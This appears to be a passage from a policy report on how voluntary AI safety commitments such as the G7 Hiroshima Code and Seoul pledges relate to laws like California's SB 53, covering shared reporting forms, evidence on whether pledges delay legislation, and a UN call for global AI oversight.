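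Law can also weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss its safety framework twice a year, but it cited regulation when it reduced this to once a year, which is how often California requires a review.

### One code for several laws

Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose using the Hiroshima Code to connect national laws that will probably remain different. The EU has one broad AI act, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have preferred rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. The aim is interoperability, meaning a company can use the same terms and much of the same work to comply in each country.

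They describe two ways to get there. In the first, the Code stays voluntary and serves as "common guidance". Companies could refer to it in contracts, and courts could consider it when deciding whether a company had been careless. If the imaginary developer Larch released its model without testing for biological risks and someone was hurt, a judge might ask why it had ignored a standard the G7 had endorsed.

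In the second, governments write the Code into their own laws by referring to it, copying its content or formally adopting it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with AI rules across the G7 and found them highly compatible. They still want additions to the Code, including a shared vocabulary, common standards for each stage of an AI system's life, and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

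Compatibility at the level of principles is fairly easy, since few governments oppose testing or transparency. It is harder to make one report satisfy several regulators. Suppose Larch wants a single document to satisfy the European Commission, California and New York. The regulators would need to agree on:

- **The subject.** A Hiroshima report describes an organisation, while the three regulators also want to know about particular models.
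- **The definitions.** Larch's model could pose a "systemic" risk in the EU without being a frontier model in California.
- **The date.** A yearly report is no use to a regulator that needs the information before a release.
- **The readers.** The Commission may see Larch's full analysis of the pathogen risk, but the public should not.
- **The consequences.** Each regulator would need the power to accept the document as compliance and to punish false statements in it.

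A realistic shared reporting form would have a common core and a separate annex for each regulator. The OECD has made a start, since most of the questions in its current form concern matters that EU law also covers. But answering those questions does not in itself count as complying with EU law.

SB 53 shows on a small scale how a law can make a voluntary standard enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Even a guidance document, which is normally not binding, would become enforceable. The mechanism covers only US federal texts and only incident reporting. The Hiroshima Code would not qualify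 even if international texts were eligible, because it sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

### What would show cause

A law that follows a pledge may have come about for other reasons. Both may have the same origin. Anthropic's 2023 framework, for example, was a model for later promises, and anyone drafting a bill could also have used it. Companies may also make pledges because they expect a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so companies that made promises in 2023 could already expect regulation.

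Comparing subjects within one law is slightly more informative than looking at dates:

| Subject | Promised at Seoul? | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Halting work if risks stay above the company's threshold | Yes | Only if the company's framework includes it |
| Reporting critical incidents by a deadline | No | Yes |
| Protecting employees who report catastrophic risks | No | Yes |

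Evidently, a promise made in Seoul was not always followed by a duty in California, and California imposed some duties without such a promise. Four subjects are too few to show whether a promise made a duty more likely.

Better evidence that pledges lead to law would be a draft, an email or an interview in which Wiener's staff described working from the Seoul text. Researchers could also compare many subjects and countries to see whether laws came sooner where a pledge already existed. The most persuasive evidence that pledges delay law would be a government paper showing that ministers had shelved a bill because of a pledge, or letters from companies asking them to do so.

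Wang and colleagues suggest that companies that sign a commitment report six months later on what they did to fulfil it and whether it changed their behaviour. These reports would help legislators judge which practices need a law, although companies have an interest in claiming that their promises made a difference.

### The United Nations deadline

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to agree the Manchester Compact.

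This will test whether governments can turn voluntary texts into a wider agreement. They have plenty to start from, since the Hiroshima Code, the Paris Call and Burnham's guardrails all cover openness about risks and sharing information on incidents. Independent oversight will be much harder, because none of the voluntary texts gives an outside body the power to inspect a developer. A year is also a short time, given that the G7, a much smaller group, needed nearly 21 months to produce a questionnaire.

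The United States is the largest obstacle. Hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Governments could get round American opposition by agreeing on very little, as the New Delhi declaration won wide support without mentioning AI safety. Even without American support, a text would be a real advance if it named a body to receive incident reports and defined what developers must report. If governments produce only another declaration in November 2027, and Britain still has no date for a bill, the argument that voluntary pledges delay law will look considerably stronger.
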